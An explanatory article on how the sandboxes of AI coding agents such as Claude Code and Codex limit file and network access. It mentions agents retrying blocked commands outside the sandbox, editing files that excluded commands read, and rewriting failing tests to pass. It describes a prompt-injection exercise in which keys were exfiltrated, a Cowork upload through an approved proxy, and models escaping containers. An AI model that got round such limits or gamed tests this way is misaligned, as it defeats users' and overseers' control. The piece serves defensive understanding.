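Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking about each one because the limits hold whatever the command does. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should make people less likely to tire and approve requests without reading them, although Anthropic doesn't say whether users paid more attention to the remaining prompts.

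### A script that starts another program

Suppose a developer asks the agent to run a script called `report.sh` in a project directory:

```
#!/bin/bash
python3 count_errors.py
```

The Python program counts the errors in a log and writes the totals to a file in the project. It then saves a second copy in the developer's home directory and sends the totals to `stats.example.org`. A command filter that checked only `./report.sh` would not detect any of this. With the sandbox on, this happens on Linux:

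1. Claude Code starts Bubblewrap, which sets up the namespaces and starts Bash inside them.
2. Bash starts the script, and the script starts Python. Each new process belongs to the same namespaces as its parent.
3. Python writes the totals to the project directory, which is writable.
4. Python tries to save the second copy. The home directory is read-only in this mount namespace, so the kernel refuses and Python reports a read-only file system.
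5. Python asks the proxy to connect to `stats.example.org`. The site is not on the list, so the connection waits until the developer allows or refuses it.

Restricted Bash would block `./report.sh` because the command contains a slash. If an administrator had put the script in a directory on PATH, a user could type `report.sh`, and Bash would run it in an unrestricted shell. The script would start Python, which could save both files and contact the site if the account had permission. Restricted Bash can block the whole script or let it do anything the account can do, but it can't let the script save the first file while blocking the second.

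### Settings that weaken the sandbox

Anthropic warns in its documentation that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". Many of the gaps it describes come from settings. For example, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

Even then, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The sandbox can fail to start when Bubblewrap is missing, or on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where a security policy stops Bubblewrap from creating user namespaces until an administrator permits it. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's environment for running Linux programs.

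When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude looks at the error and can ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed, and in auto mode a classifier decides. But an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so someone who wrote a rule for `curl` only to avoid repeated prompts has also allowed it to run without the sandbox. This is an awkward default for agents that tend to look for workarounds after a refusal.

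Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a version of the documentation from June 2026, gives a configuration for organizations that closes all three gaps:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The first setting turns the sandbox on. The second prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't start. The third, labeled strict sandbox mode in Claude Code's menu, stops the agent from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could turn these retries back on for a user who had turned them off, so a developer who downloaded someone else's project might have had a weaker sandbox than they thought.

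Strict mode still allows exceptions that users list in advance. A user might exclude `docker compose`, which starts a group of containers, because Docker doesn't work in the sandbox. Claude Code matches these exceptions against the command's text, as it does with deny rules, but here a failed match keeps the restriction in place. If the agent calls Docker by its full path, for example, the command stays in the sandbox. The greater danger is that the agent can edit the files an excluded command reads. `docker compose` follows instructions in a file that is often in the project, so the agent can change those instructions and then run the command with the user's full access.

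Docker also shows a limit on inheritance, because its command-line program passes requests to a background service that was already running outside the sandbox and so did not inherit the sandbox's limits. A sandboxed command that could reach this service could have it do work without those limits. Programs on the same machine usually make such connections through Unix sockets. On Linux, Claude Code blocks these with a seccomp filter, but users may have to install the filter separately, and the sandbox will run without it.

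Several of Claude Code's tools run outside the sandbox, including the built-in tools that read files, edit them and fetch web pages, and local MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent additional tools. Permission rules cover the built-in tools, but a sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the Read tool. The University of Vermont's guide for staff and students, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, calls overlooking this the most common mistake about the sandbox. A user can protect a file of passwords from both shell commands and the Read tool with a permission rule that denies Read access to it, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's limits.

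A container around the whole agent, like the one that stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm, also covers such tools. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code users can get similar coverage by running the entire program, including its tools and helper processes, inside a container or the package that provides its sandbox.

### Codex's different defaults

OpenAI's Codex builds its sandbox from much the same parts but has different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses Bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, and a native sandbox on Windows. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that in its default mode, Codex automatically applies these limits to its own file operations and to the programs it starts.

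| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Working directory, a temporary directory and added directories | Workspace and temporary directories |
| Network access | Allowed sites, through a proxy | None |
| The project's Git records | Writable, except for hooks and settings | Read-only |
| Built-in file tools | Outside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox |

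Because of the last difference, Codex needs separate rules for fewer tools, although MCP servers and connections to other applications still have their own controls. Making all of Git's records read-only is simpler than picking out the dangerous files, but an agent would presumably need approval to commit a change, since committing writes to those records.

Codex's default network setting is stricter than Claude Code's. But if a user turns on network access in the ordinary workspace mode without also turning on Codex's proxy feature, commands can connect to any site, whereas approving a site in Claude Code allows only that site. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents a newer system of profiles, still in beta, in which users set file and network rules together. With these profiles, Codex on macOS won't run a command if it can't enforce the chosen policy, which is safer than running it without a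 sandbox.

Codex also lets commands run outside the sandbox if the user, or a second agent that reviews requests, approves. Its `danger-full-access` mode has no sandbox. OpenAI advises against this mode for ordinary use but recommends it inside some containers, where Bubblewrap may not work and the container can provide the limits instead. A malicious project could still send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex login details.

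### Harm within the limits

A sandbox doesn't block harmful changes in a directory where writing is allowed. The agent can still delete half the project or change a failing test so that it always passes. A command filter can add some of the missing checks. In Claude Code, for example, a rule that requires the user's approval before `git push` still applies when the sandbox is on.

Files that the agent writes can also do harm later. OpenAI warns about scripts, build steps and the commands that package managers run automatically. If the agent changes the project's test script and the developer then runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the new script has the developer's full access. Claude Code protects shell startup files and Git hooks for this reason, but it can't make every script in a project read-only, because editing them is often the agent's job, so developers have to review the changes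 before running them. OpenAI also recommends committing to Git often, so that a bad change is easy to undo.

Limits on files and on the network depend on each other. In February 2026, during an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read a file of access keys for Amazon's cloud service and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would reliably stop this, since the instruction came from the user and the model detected nothing unusual in it. Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read that file by default, so unless the user had also denied access to it, only the network limit could stop the keys from being sent out.

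The network limit can also fail if the attacker can use an approved site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine that can contact only certain addresses, including Anthropic's service. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy that enforced the limit allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic has since made the proxy reject any request that doesn't carry the session's own key. A Claude Code user who allows a site as broad as GitHub takes a similar risk, because anyone can have an account there.

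A sandbox also depends on the kernel having no exploitable errors, and the kernel features that sandboxes use have had some. One example, cited in Bubblewrap's documentation, is CVE-2016-3135, a flaw introduced with user namespaces that let a local user become root. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 18 tasks in containers to which known weaknesses had been added. The strongest model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped at least once in every task. Administrators can install kernel updates promptly and check for the configuration mistakes that caused many of those weaknesses. They can also run the container inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, so that a process that escapes the container must still escape the virtual machine.

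Anthropic reports that two older components, seccomp and the software that runs its virtual machines, have been dependable across its products, while the proxy it wrote for Cowork failed. One company's experience isn't enough to show how often each part fails, but new code around a well-tested sandbox evidently needs as much checking as the sandbox itself.

### The four kinds of limit compared

The table assumes that each limit is on and that nobody has added exceptions to it.

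| | Who enforces the limit | Do child processes inherit it? | What has to be trusted | What work remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Bash | Bash, as it carries out each command | No, once a child runs another program | Bash, and every feature of every permitted program | A few simple tasks, such as reading logs |
| Command filter | The agent's harness, before the shell starts | No | The filter's reading of the text, and whatever an allowed command goes on to do | Almost anything, with some interruptions and false alarms |
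| Rebuilt shell | The interpreter, as it carries out each command | It starts no other programs | The interpreter, its commands and its checks on file paths | Tasks that need only the commands its developers have written |
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, with a proxy for allowed sites | Yes | The kernel, the configuration, the proxy and any tools left outside | Most software development, within the permitted directories and sites |
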